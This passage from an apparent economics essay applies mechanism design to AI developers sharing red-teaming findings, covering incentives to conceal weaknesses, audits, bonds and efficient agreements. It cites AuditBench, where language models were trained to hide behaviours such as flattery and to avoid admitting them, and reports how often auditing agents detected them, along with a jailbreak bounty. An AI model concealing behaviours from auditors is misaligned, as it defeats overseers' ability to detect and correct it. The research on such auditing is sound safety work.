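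The theorem can fail when costs and values take only a few possible levels. If the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile exchange, so a designer who models only two types of each party may miss the problem. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or their wealth affects their choices enough. This exception probably matters less for large companies than for individuals, since a single exchange of findings puts little of a large company's wealth at stake.

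Shared ownership is a more practical solution. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983* work through a case in which each party owns half of the good. Suppose two developers jointly own a red team that can test only one model this month, and each values its services at between 0 and 100. Each reports its value, and the one with the higher report gets the team and pays the other a third of that report, so a developer that wins with a value of 60 pays 20. Honesty is best because neither developer knows whether it will be buying or selling. A seller would like to overstate its value and a buyer would like to understate it, and under this rule the two incentives cancel out. A pool could use the same approach for tests its members develop together, but it would be harder to apply to findings, which start out with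 a single owner.

### Why a larger pool may achieve less

Suppose several developers are considering buying a shared suite of safety tests that costs 40 per developer. Each values the suite at either 20 or 100, with equal probability and independently of the others. All must agree to the terms, and none can be prevented from using the suite once it exists.

Two developers can manage this without any loss. If only one of them values the suite at 100, it pays 60 and the other pays 20. If both do, they pay 40 each, and if neither does, they don't buy. A developer with a value of 100 expects a gain of 50 from honesty and 40 from claiming a value of 20. Larger groups do much worse, even with the best possible terms:

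| Developers | Chance that the suite is worth buying | Highest chance that an honest, voluntary agreement buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 6 | 89% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Under 2% |

In a large group, one report hardly affects whether the purchase goes ahead, so a developer that values the suite at 100 has little to lose by claiming 20. Nobody will then contribute much more than 20, so contributions will cover only about half the cost. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved more generally that when types are independent and everyone must agree, the probability that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everyone knows from the start that the project is worthwhile.

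A pool can avoid this result because it can exclude developers who don't pay. In a large group, a fee of 80 for access to the suite would attract the half that values it at 100 and would roughly cover the cost. But the other half would go without, and the group would lose half of the possible gain. The excluded developers may also be the ones whose models most need testing, because each developer values the suite by its own gain, not the public's.

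Gresik and Satterthwaite show in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that the loss from private information in a market shrinks as the number of traders grows. It may therefore be easier for a large pool to run an exchange of individual fixes than to finance something that benefits everyone.

### Findings that matter more to others

In all these cases, each developer knows what an exchange is worth to itself. Red-teaming findings are harder to handle because the finder may also know what they are worth to everyone else.

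Suppose a finding is either severe or minor, and only the finder can tell which. Sharing a severe finding costs the finder 50 and is worth 100 to the others. Sharing a minor one costs the finder 10 and is worth 5 to the others. The pool should therefore share only severe findings. To get finders to share them, it must pay at least 50 more for a finding reported as severe than for one reported as minor. But then a finder with a minor finding could gain at least 40 by reporting it as severe. No system of payments based only on the finder's report can prevent this, even if the pool has unlimited money and membership is compulsory.

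*The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects* (Forges, Mertens and Vohra, 2002) uses a simple test for a player with two types. It compares the total the two types would get from the pool's decisions, excluding payments, if both were honest with the total they would get if each posed as the other. Payments can make honesty worthwhile only if the honest total is at least as large. Here the honest total is −50 and the dishonest one is −10, so no payments can make honesty worthwhile under this rule. This is because the finding that others need most is also the most damaging to share.

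In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved that such failures are nearly unavoidable when each player's private information has several dimensions, affects the others' payoffs and is independent of what the others know. This is because the finder has the same incentive to report either of two findings if sharing them would hurt the finder equally, however much they differ in value to everyone else.

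A pool can still achieve part of the gain. In an example in Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, a seller knows whether its goods are good or bad, and the buyer doesn't. Under one honest agreement, a seller of bad goods sells all of them at 30 a unit, and a seller of good ones sells only a third of its stock, at 50 a unit. Bad goods are worth 20 a unit to the seller, so an honest seller of bad goods makes 10 a unit on its whole stock. If it claimed they were good, it would make 30 a unit on a third of the stock, which is the same total. A pool might similarly have to limit how many good tests a developer can sell, so that others don't pass off poor tests at the same price.

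### Using one developer's report to check another's

Correlated findings make honesty easier to obtain. The two developers from earlier each think it 80% likely that the other's result matches their own. Suppose a third member pays each of them 10 if their reports match and collects 40 from each if they don't. An honest developer expects to break even: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. A developer that lies expects to lose 30: 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30.

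Forges and colleagues report that with three or more players, none of whom knows everything, payments of this kind exist for nearly all beliefs. The payments always balance, and the pool can scale them up until they outweigh any other gain from lying. So correlation could, in principle, solve even the problem of severe and minor findings.

The scheme has serious practical weaknesses. The payments must grow quickly as the correlation between the developers' results weakens. If their results matched only 52% of the time, making a lie cost 30 on average would require each developer to receive 360 for a match and pay 390 for a mismatch. The terms also depend on odds that the developers can estimate only roughly. Worse, the developers would earn more by both always reporting that they found nothing than by being honest, because their reports would always match and each would collect 10 every time.

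### Competitors who want to look strong

A developer may also lie to influence what a rival does outside the pool. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Ziv, 1993) studies this problem for firms that report their costs to competitors that cannot check them.

For example, suppose two developers sell similar services at a price of 100 minus their total output. One has a known cost of 10 per unit. The other's cost is 10 if its red team found little, or 40 if it found weaknesses that need expensive safeguards. The first developer produces 40 units if it believes its rival's cost is 40, but only 30 if it believes the cost is 10. If the second developer's cost is 40, it therefore earns 100 by reporting honestly and 225 by convincing the first that its cost is 10. If its cost is 10, it earns 900 by convincing the first of that and 625 if the first believes its cost is 40. Without payments, the second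 developer will claim to have found little in either case.

Payments can fix this particular example, because a developer with a low cost gains 275 from being believed, while a developer with a high cost gains only 125 from lying. The rival could charge 100 for a report of low cost and pay 60 for a report of high cost. A developer with a high cost would then get 160 by telling the truth and 125 by lying. If the two costs are equally likely, both developers also expect to do better than they would without any reports. Awkwardly, a developer that found little has to pay its competitor to report this.

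### A 2026 model of rivals that pool warnings

Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model a similar problem among competing firms that each see part of a shared risk. The main example is money laundering. Each bank trains a detection model on its own transactions and sends the model, but not the data, to a coordinator, who combines the models and returns the result. Better detection helps every bank. But stronger warnings also reveal information to competitors, annoy customers and lead to investigations that the bank has to pay for, so each bank has a reason to understate the risks it sees.

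The proposed remedy is to give each bank credit for the accuracy of its warnings. A bank reports a probability r that a transaction is illicit. Once the truth is known, the bank earns 1 − (r − y)², where y is 1 if the transaction was illicit and 0 if it wasn't. A bank that thinks the probability is 60% expects 0.76 from reporting 60% and about 0.746 from reporting 48%. Reporting its true estimate always gives a bank the highest expected credit. The credits could be lower regulatory penalties or better access to the shared model. They also need to cover transactions that turn out to be legitimate, because if only confirmed crimes earned credit, banks would do best by calling everything illicit.

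Ni and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, or nearly one, under several assumptions. The truth about a transaction must be equally likely to emerge whatever the bank reported. Investigations must depend mainly on the combined warnings, and no single bank may dominate the total. The credits must also outweigh the costs of investigations and leaks. Any remaining temptation to understate risk shrinks in proportion to the number of banks, so the result is less reassuring for a pool of six AI developers than for a network of hundreds of banks.

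In the paper's simulations, banks that work alone achieve 54% of the best possible welfare. Compulsory sharing without the credits achieves 56%, and sharing with them achieves 87%. The paper also proves that when competition is intense enough, voluntary sharing without incentives is worse than no sharing at all. Despite the paper's title, this result concerns voluntary pools, not mandates, and the proof assumes that intense competition makes reports almost worthless.

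A separate test on 1.4 million synthetic transactions gives less reason for concern. Banks working alone missed 21.9% of illicit transactions. Pooling reduced this to 19.8% when every bank understated its results by a fifth, and to 10.4% when all were honest. Even the dishonest pool did somewhat better than no pool on the paper's main measure of accuracy. However, honest pooling raised false alarms to 5.7% of legitimate transactions, from 2.8% for banks working alone. The researchers imposed the understatement themselves, so the test measures the effect of such lies but doesn't show how much banks would lie.

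AI developers could use similar credits for predictions that others will eventually test, such as the probability that an attack found on one model will also work on the others. The credits would work less well for a weakness in a single developer's model. If the developer leaves it out of its report and nobody else finds it, there may never be any evidence to score the report against.

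## Using proof and audits against concealed findings

A developer can lie about its red-teaming by reporting a weakness that doesn't exist or by keeping quiet about one that does. Invented findings are fairly easy to deal with. If a developer says a certain prompt gets weapon instructions out of its model, a tester with access to the model can try the prompt, and the pool can ignore any finding the tester fails to reproduce. But testing prompts can't prove that the developer has reported everything it found.

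In the running example, Developer 1 can gain by concealing findings but not by exaggerating them. Suppose the pool requires Developer 1 to contribute half of what joining is worth to it, and the Tester checks its report. That half is 45 if Developer 1's exposure is high and 15 if it is low. These are the *confirmed-report terms*. An honest Developer 1 gains the other half. Without the check, a Developer 1 with high exposure could claim low exposure, contribute 15 and gain 75, 30 more than by reporting honestly. A Developer 1 with low exposure would lose by exaggerating, because it would contribute 45 for something worth 30. Demanding proof of every reported finding therefore achieves nothing here, because the pool needs a reason to believe a developer that reports little.

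### When silence gives a developer away

Customers' suspicion of silence can sometimes be enough to make developers disclose their findings. Suppose a model's score on a safety test is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and its developer can prove the score or stay silent but can't fake it. If customers assumed that silent developers had the average score of 50, those with 75 or 100 would publish. The remaining silent developers would average 25, so those with 50 would publish too. That would lower the average to 12.5, and those with 25 would also publish. Only developers with a score of 0 would have nothing to gain from publishing, so customers could infer that any silent developer had scored 0.

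Economists call this process *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version using an argument he credits to Sanford Grossman, whose own paper appeared the same year. In his model, a salesman who earns more when the buyer buys more has several pieces of data about a product, any of which he can withhold but not falsify. As long as the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman discloses everything relevant, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

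A pool could use the same logic by charging 45 unless a developer proves that its exposure is low. But it is hard to find anything that would count as proof. Milgrom notes that his result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests modelling concealment by treating the number of pieces of data as random and unverifiable, but does not pursue the idea. Red-teaming resembles that case, since rivals know that a developer tests its models but not how many weaknesses it found.

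Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered an explanation for why managers withhold information in such situations. If investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows anything, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no news. In the test-score example, suppose half of all developers never ran the test. Customers would estimate a silent developer's score at about 39. Developers who scored 50 or more would publish, and those who scored 0 or 25 would stay silent. If 90% of developers had run the test, the estimate would fall to about 18, and only those who scored 0 would stay silent.

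A pool could therefore put more pressure on its members by having them register each red-teaming exercise before it starts. The other members would know which results to expect, and a missing result would look bad. But a developer could still test in secret first and register only the exercises it expected to go well.

The ability to hide bad results may also affect what developers build. In an example from *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), a manager chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. The manager cares only about what an observer believes the project is worth, and has a 50% chance of obtaining proof of the outcome. If the observer expects the safe project, and so assumes a value of 4 when shown nothing, the manager can secretly choose the risky one, show proof of a 6 and hide proof of a 0. The observer's estimate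 then averages 4.5. But the observer foresees this, so the manager ends up choosing the risky project and the estimate averages 3. Similarly, a developer that can hide bad test results has more reason to gamble on a training method that sometimes leaves serious weaknesses.

Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider a challenger who wants to publicise bad outcomes. The manager becomes too cautious if the challenger is more likely to have proof, but chooses the better project if both are equally likely to have it. This is an argument for giving an outside tester roughly as much access to a model as the developer's own red team has.

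### Silence that everyone has reason to keep

Unravelling can fail even when everyone knows a developer has something to disclose. Suppose a customer knows a model is weak in either medicine or law, with equal probability, and the developer can prove which. The customer gets 1 from switching to a rival that is strong where the model is weak, 0 from switching to the other rival, and 0.9 from staying. If the developer says nothing, the customer does best by staying. The developer would lose the customer by revealing either weakness, so it keeps quiet in both cases.

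In other equilibria, the customer always learns the truth. These depend on the customer treating silence as a sign of, say, weakness in medicine, although a developer whose model is weak in law has just as much reason to keep quiet. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, use a political version of this example to argue for ruling out such equilibria. They call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group of types could gain by announcing a change of strategy that only those types are able and willing to join, assuming the receiver interprets the announcement correctly. In this example, both types could announce that they will stay silent, so only the equilibrium with silence survives. A coalition here is a set of types that a single sender might have, whereas in Myerson's theory it is a group of players.

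Gieczewski and Titova assume that there is one sender, whose payoff depends on what the receiver believes but not directly on the sender's type, and that each type has its own set of possible messages. They prove that every equilibrium sorts the types into groups ranked by payoff, and that each group uses evidence that no lower-ranked type can produce. The coalition-proof equilibria come from forming the group with the highest possible payoff first, then the group with the highest possible payoff among the remaining types, and so on. Such an equilibrium may not exist, but they give several conditions under which it does.

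This helps explain why voluntary disclosure fails in the running example. Suppose the pool charges more when it thinks high exposure is more likely. A Developer 1 with low exposure would like to set itself apart, but it can only say that it has no serious findings to show, and a Developer 1 with high exposure can say the same. So neither discloses anything unless the pool creates new evidence.

### Contracts that depend on the facts

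The problem is much easier if the truth becomes known before the parties settle their accounts. *Two-person bargaining with verifiable information* (de Clippel and Minelli, 2002; journal version 2004) studies Myerson's bargaining solution when types are verifiable. A contract can then depend on the types, so the incentive constraints disappear. The paper gives an exact characterisation of the outcome when one party has all the bargaining power, and extends Myerson's axioms to the case where both have some.

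de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, give an example with a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier. The supplier privately knows whether it will have an old or a new chip, and the manufacturer knows whether its other components are old or new. A laptop with old components earns 12 million dollars whichever chip it contains. One with new components earns 15 million with a new chip and 9 million with an old one. Each party thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new hardware.

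If the supplier and manufacturer both knew everything, Nash's bargaining solution would give the supplier, which dislikes risk, a third of the profit. But the supplier doesn't know what the other components are, so a contract that promised a third in every case would leave it uncertain about its payment. Myerson's solution, adapted to verifiable types, pays 4.5 million for a new chip and 3.5 million for an old one, whatever the other components are. This gives the supplier the same average payment without the risk. The contract works because the manufacturer can see which chip arrives. Otherwise, a supplier with an old chip could gain a million by calling it new.

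Some concealed weaknesses will also be discovered, perhaps through an accident or by an outside researcher, and a pool could adjust contributions then, but others may stay hidden for years.

### How many low reports to re-test

If developers won't reveal their findings voluntarily, the pool can use audits. Suppose the Tester re-tests the models of some developers that report low exposure, and the pool imposes a penalty of 100 for concealment. Developer 1 gains 30 by concealing a weakness, so the chance of detection must be at least 0.3 to deter this. If a re-test catches a concealed weakness 60% of the time, the Tester must re-test at least half of the developers that report low exposure. It doesn't need to re-test those that report high exposure, since nobody gains by falsely reporting it. If everyone is honest, only 20% of reports are low, so the Tester re-tests one developer in ten.

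Re-tests can also lead to false accusations. If 5% of re-tests wrongly indicate concealment, an honest Developer 1 with low exposure expects to lose 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5, which leaves it 12.5 of its gain of 15. In general, let G be the gain from concealment, P the penalty, d the chance that a re-test catches concealment and f the false-alarm rate. The pool must re-test a share a of low reports such that

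a × d × P ≥ G.

At the smallest such share, an honest developer with low exposure expects to lose a × f × P = G × f/d.

The last expression does not depend on the penalty. If the penalty were tripled to 300, the pool would need to re-test only a sixth of low reports, but honest developers would still lose 2.5 on average because they would lose larger amounts less often. Only more accurate tests or a smaller gain from lying can reduce that average loss. The figures below assume a penalty of 100.

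| Chance of catching concealment | False-alarm rate | Low reports to re-test | Expected loss of an honest developer with low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| 30% | 5% | 100% | 5 |

If the false-alarm rate were more than half the detection rate, honest developers with low exposure would do better to stay out.

Audits must also be worth their cost. Under the confirmed-report terms, Developer 2 receives 39 on average, half of the total gain of 78. Without checks, the pool could give Developer 2 that much only by sometimes turning away a Developer 1 with low exposure, which would reduce the total gain by about 1.3. Since the Tester re-tests one developer in ten, audits are cheaper only if each costs less than about 13. They would be worth more in a pool where low exposure was more common or where turning developers away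 reduced the gain more.

### How often a second tester finds the same weakness

No study published by December 2026 seems to have measured how often independent red teams find the same weaknesses in the same AI model. The closest evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and to avoid admitting them. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. It succeeded in 58% with the most effective extra tool, which gave the model many different text openings to continue.

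That average is close to the assumed 60%, but detection rates varied widely between behaviours. The basic agent detected a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A developer knows which weakness it is hiding and may have a good idea of how hard it is to find. If the chance of detection is 17 in 64, re-testing half of low reports with a penalty of 100 gives an expected penalty of only about 13, less than the 30 gained by concealment. Even if the pool re-tested every low report, the penalty would have to be at least 113 to deter concealment. The pool should therefore set its penalties and re-tests for the weaknesses that are hardest to find, which are also the ones outsiders are least likely to discover on their own.

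The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so a pool that acted on every guess would accuse many honest developers. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model would probably do better.

Studies of AI systems that look for flaws in ordinary software also suggest that one search misses many of them. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a single pass found on average 68% of the known flaws that the same model found in four passes. Four passes by four different models found slightly more than four passes by the best one. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that the best model found 60% of the 265 security flaws the models found between them, and that 14% of the flaws were found by only one model. A pool could therefore catch more by using several different testers, although they might all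 miss some of the same weaknesses.

Rediscovery can be much rarer when a tester is looking for one particular flaw. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the target bug in 5 of 18 attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 of 18, though newer models may well do better. Among human researchers, rediscovery becomes more common over time. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), older data from the research organisation RAND show that someone else also discovers under 1% of software flaws within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years.

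The instructions given to testers also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then reported 22,500 automated attacks that varied the instructions but kept the attacking model and its method fixed. Instructions that contained examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and those that defined the harm with fewer. Naming a broad risk or a very specific one worked better than naming one in between. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may use instructions with almost nothing in common, so the Tester should ask for the developer's instructions and also write some of its own.

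### Telling concealment from an honest miss

These results also cast doubt on the assumed false-alarm rate of 5%. If two careful searches often find different weaknesses, a re-test will sometimes find a serious one that the developer honestly missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often overlook flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. If 20% of re-tests found a serious weakness that the developer had honestly missed, and the pool treated each case as concealment, an honest developer with low exposure would lose 10 of its 15.

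When a re-test finds something, the pool could instead inspect the developer's internal records and penalise the developer only if the records show that it already knew. Suppose this lowers the chance of catching real concealment from 60% to 45% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 1%. The pool would then have to re-test two-thirds of low reports, but an honest developer would lose only about 0.7.

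A developer can avoid having incriminating records by not looking for weaknesses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. In the running example, a developer that skipped its tests could truthfully report that it had found nothing serious and contribute 15. A pool could respond by requiring a minimum amount of testing before it accepts a low report. Or it could raise the contribution whenever a re-test finds a serious weakness, whether or not the developer knew about it. That would give developers a reason to search thoroughly, but it would also raise contributions for developers that had honestly missed a weakness.

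### Collecting the penalty

A penalty of 100 is more than Developer 1 gains from membership, so a developer caught concealing a weakness might leave rather than pay. The pool could sue, but courts in England and the United States may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far out of proportion to the harm. Kolt and colleagues suggest an alternative for voluntary reporting schemes, in which developers would pay a bond before joining and get it back in stages as long as they participated in good faith. They do not say how large the bond should be or how quickly it should be returned.

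In the audit calculation, with a detection rate of 60%, a bond of 100 deters concealment if the pool re-tests half of low reports. Once the pool has returned a quarter of the bond, it must re-test two-thirds of them. When only 50 remains, it must re-test them all, and below 50 even re-testing them all does not deter concealment. The pool should therefore keep at least 50 until it has checked the developer's last report. It would make sense to hold the bond in an account that pays interest, because a developer that could earn 5% elsewhere would otherwise lose 5 a year on a bond of 100, twice what it expects to lose from false alarms. Whoever judges a case should not receive the forfeited money, because that would give them a reason to find the developer guilty.

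Exclusion from the pool is another possible penalty. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive any. If the pool renewed its agreement every year, an honest Developer 1 would gain 39 a year on average, so exclusion would have to last about two and a half years for it to lose 100. But Developer 2 would also lose 39 a year while Developer 1 was out, and might soon want to let it back in.

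Governments have stronger tools. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and regulator-approved auditors to help detect it. They also propose protecting companies from liability arising from taking part, which would make disclosure less costly and so reduce the gain from concealment.

### Padding reports with trivial findings

Where a pool pays for findings, developers are tempted to report too much rather than conceal. Requiring proof prevents them from inventing weaknesses, but they can still submit large numbers of trivial ones. Similar problems are common in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) cites several accounts of AI-generated reports flooding curl, a widely used open-source program.

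Screening helps, but it takes work even in a small programme. In a bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic received 113 reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and kept 85. The reports it removed included attacks on the wrong subject and reports that participants had replaced with new versions. Participants also had to identify the messages they had sent to the model so that Anthropic could verify the attacks.

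A refundable deposit can make it unprofitable to pad submissions with trivial findings. Suppose the pool pays 5 for each finding it accepts, and a trivial finding costs 0.5 to write up and has a 20% chance of acceptance. The sender then gains 0.5 on average from each trivial finding. If the sender must also put down a deposit of 1, which the pool keeps if it rejects the finding, the sender loses 0.3 on average instead. A serious finding that costs the same to write up and has a 90% chance of acceptance still earns the sender 3.9 on average.

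A developer might also use padding to conceal a serious weakness, burying it among hundreds of minor ones and later pointing out that it had reported everything. In one version of the sales model in Milgrom's paper, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman picks the most flattering. To avoid this, a pool with a small staff could ask each developer to rank its findings by severity, then read the most serious first. If the Tester later found a severe weakness far down the list, the developer would have to explain why it ranked that weakness so low.

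## Finding efficient agreements by linear programming

A pool that can't check reports can still choose among many honest agreements, but some of them waste gains its members could have had. The table lists four agreements Developer 1 and Developer 2 could sign without the Tester. Under the *half-admission terms*, a developer that reports high exposure joins and contributes 45, its fair contribution according to Myerson's theory. A developer that reports low exposure contributes nothing, but joins only with probability one half. A Developer 1 with high exposure gains 45 by telling the truth and 0.5 × 90 = 45 by lying, so it has no reason to lie.

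| Terms | Developer 1, low exposure | Developer 1, high exposure | Developer 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone joins free | 30 | 90 | 0 | 78 |
| Single-price terms | 0 | 60 | 30 | 78 |
| Half-admission terms | 15 | 45 | 36 | 75 |
| Join for 90 or stay out | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

An incentive-compatible mechanism is *incentive-efficient* when no other such mechanism is better for every type of every player. (A slightly stricter version also rules out a mechanism if another is better for one type and no worse for the rest.) Moving from any row of the table to another makes somebody worse off, so none of the four rules out another. To show that an agreement is efficient, however, a designer has to compare it with every possible honest agreement, which can be done with linear programming.

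### Why efficiency should be judged at the interim stage

Although only one of the two types of Developer 1 exists, the definition treats them as separate people, because a developer that already knows its findings doesn't care what it would have received with different ones.

Judging the agreements ex ante, by their average payoffs, can give a different answer. Suppose the pool charged everyone 37. Developer 1 would gain 41 on average and Developer 2 would gain 37, compared with 39 and 36 under the half-admission terms. Both would prefer this price if they signed before any red-teaming. But a Developer 1 that had already found its exposure to be low would lose 7 by joining, so it would refuse. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies how the timing of such commitments affects what contracts can achieve.

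Ex post efficiency is too strict a test. It rejects the half-admission terms because a developer that the pool turns away could have gained 30 by joining. Honest, voluntary terms that never turn Developer 1 away give Developer 2 at most 30, so the test would reject any honest, voluntary terms that give Developer 2 more, even when no honest agreement is better for everyone.

If an agreement fails the interim test, everyone knows that everyone would prefer some other honest agreement, whatever each has found. Holmstrom and Myerson showed that a designer looking for such improvements needs to check only events that are common knowledge. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* extends this result to players whose beliefs do not come from any prior, which is useful if developers can't agree on probabilities.

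### Whether members would vote to change the rule

Members might still vote to replace an efficient agreement. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule *durable* if it survives such votes, and show that durable rules exist. *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games* (Serrano and Vohra, 2005) describes the test. Each member knows its own type and votes on a proposed new rule, which replaces the old one only if the vote is unanimous. If the proposal fails, the pool applies the old rule to reports the members have already made, so nobody can use the failed vote to manipulate the old rule.

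In the running example, every efficient agreement passes this test because only Developer 1 has private information. Suppose a proposal would win Developer 1's vote only when its exposure was high. The pool could have written an agreement from the start that applied the new terms to high exposure and the old terms to low exposure. Developer 1 would still have reason to report honestly and nobody would be worse off, so the old agreement can't have been efficient in the stricter sense.

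When both sides have private information, they may unanimously reject an efficient rule. Suppose developers A and B must choose a joint test programme. Each is equally likely to have few or many findings, independently of the other, and their payoffs are as follows.

| Test programme | A, few findings | A, many findings | B, few findings | B, many findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
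| Standard | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Intensive | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

Their contract prescribes the standard programme if B reports many findings. If B reports few, it prescribes the light programme when A also reports few and the intensive one when A reports many. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no honest rule gives the four types a higher combined payoff, so the contract is efficient.

Suppose someone proposes the light programme in all cases. If A has few findings, it votes in favour, since it would get 2 instead of an average of 1.5. B knows that the proposal can pass only if A has few findings. B would then get 2 instead of 1 if B has many findings, and 2 either way if B has few, so it has no reason to object. The proposal therefore passes whenever A has few findings.

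But if B expects this vote, the original contract no longer keeps it honest. If B has few findings, it can expect 1 from an honest report. If it claims many, it gets 2 when the proposal passes and 1 when it fails, an average of 1.5. The contract made B honest only because a report of many findings ruled out the light programme. A pool should therefore either choose a durable rule or forbid amendments between the reports and the decision.

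Votes can also reveal findings. In Serrano and Vohra's model, members can veto a proposal anonymously, but in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) everyone learns who vetoed a mechanism and revises their beliefs. A pool with many members could keep its ballots secret, but in a pool of two, a member that voted yes would know the other had voted no if the proposal was vetoed.

### Setting up the linear programme

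To find efficient agreements, the designer gives each type of each player a weight λᵢ(tᵢ) and looks for the honest mechanism with the highest weighted total:

maximise Σ λᵢ(tᵢ) Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ),

where the sum runs over all players and all their types. The variables are the probabilities μ(d | t) of each joint decision d after each combination of reports t. They can't be negative, and they must sum to 1 for each combination. They must also satisfy every incentive constraint and, if members are free to refuse, every participation constraint.

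The problem is a linear programme because each expected payoff is a sum of probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. Including a price y would make it nonlinear, because y is multiplied by the probability of sharing, q. In his Nobel lecture, Myerson solves this by using the expected payment, x = qy, as the variable instead of the price.

Any mechanism that solves the programme with positive weights is incentive-efficient, because an improvement for one type that hurt no other would raise the weighted total. Conversely, every incentive-efficient mechanism solves the programme for some set of positive weights. The payoffs that honest mechanisms can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and solving the programme finds the point furthest in the direction set by the weights. A designer can therefore find every efficient agreement by varying the weights.

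A pool of six developers, each with three possible severity levels, has 3⁶ = 729 combinations of types. With ten possible joint decisions, the programme has 7,290 variables. It has only 36 incentive constraints, because each developer has three types and each type could falsely report either of the other two. There are also 18 participation constraints, one for each type of each developer. An ordinary computer can solve a programme of this size in seconds.

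The designer's harder task is to supply the payoffs. A single incentive constraint in this programme contains up to 4,860 terms, because it covers ten decisions and 243 combinations of the other developers' types, once for the honest report and once for the lie. More detailed types quickly make the programme unmanageable. With the 1,024 types per developer in the earlier example, six developers would have about 10¹⁸ combinations.

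If the developers are interchangeable, only the number at each severity level matters, so the 729 combinations reduce to 28.

### Virtual utility

The solution to a linear programme includes a multiplier for each constraint, which is the rate at which the best weighted total rises as the constraint is relaxed. Let αᵢ(rᵢ | tᵢ) be the multiplier on the constraint that stops type tᵢ from reporting rᵢ. It is zero unless the constraint binds, meaning that the type is indifferent between honesty and that lie. In the running example, the multiplier on the constraint that stops a high-exposure Developer 1 from reporting low exposure will turn out to be 0.1. If that type could be relied on to resist a gain of 10 from lying, the best weighted total would rise by 1.

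The multipliers let a designer move the incentive constraints into the objective. The resulting expression, called the Lagrangian, is the weighted total plus each multiplier times the amount by which honesty beats the corresponding lie:

Σ λᵢ(tᵢ) Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) + Σ αᵢ(rᵢ | tᵢ) [Uᵢ(μ | tᵢ) − Uᵢ(μ, rᵢ | tᵢ)].

A decision that follows a report of tᵢ enters this expression in two ways. It affects the honest payoff of type tᵢ, and it affects what other types could get by posing as tᵢ. Collecting everything that multiplies a given decision produces the player's *virtual utility*. When types are independent, it is

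vᵢ(d, t) = [(λᵢ(tᵢ) + Σ αᵢ(rᵢ | tᵢ)) uᵢ(d, t) − Σ αᵢ(tᵢ | sᵢ) uᵢ(d, (sᵢ, t₋ᵢ))] / p(tᵢ).

The first part is the type's real payoff multiplied by its weight, which increases with each binding constraint on lies the type could tell. The second part subtracts what the same decision would be worth to each type sᵢ that is tempted to imitate this type. Dividing by p(tᵢ) corrects for how often the type occurs. If types are correlated, each subtracted term is also multiplied by p(t₋ᵢ | sᵢ)/p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ), because the imitator has different beliefs about the other players.

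Myerson (1984), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, says that a type tempted to lie *jeopardizes* the type it would imitate. Virtual utility exaggerates the difference between the two types. A decision that helps the honest type but would help an impostor even more may have a low or negative virtual value, because the pool has to compensate the tempted type for staying honest.

As Salamanca sets out, an honest mechanism is incentive-efficient exactly when there are weights and multipliers that meet two conditions. Every positive multiplier must belong to a binding constraint, and after every combination of reports, the mechanism must choose only decisions that maximise the players' total virtual utility. A designer can therefore check an agreement one combination at a time. Ledyard and Palfrey's *A general characterization of interim efficient mechanisms for independent linear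 environments* (2007) proves a similar result for voluntary agreements when types are independent, each type is a single number, and players can make payments. The efficient rules maximise a virtual surplus and use taxes to keep players honest.

### Why the half-admission terms are efficient

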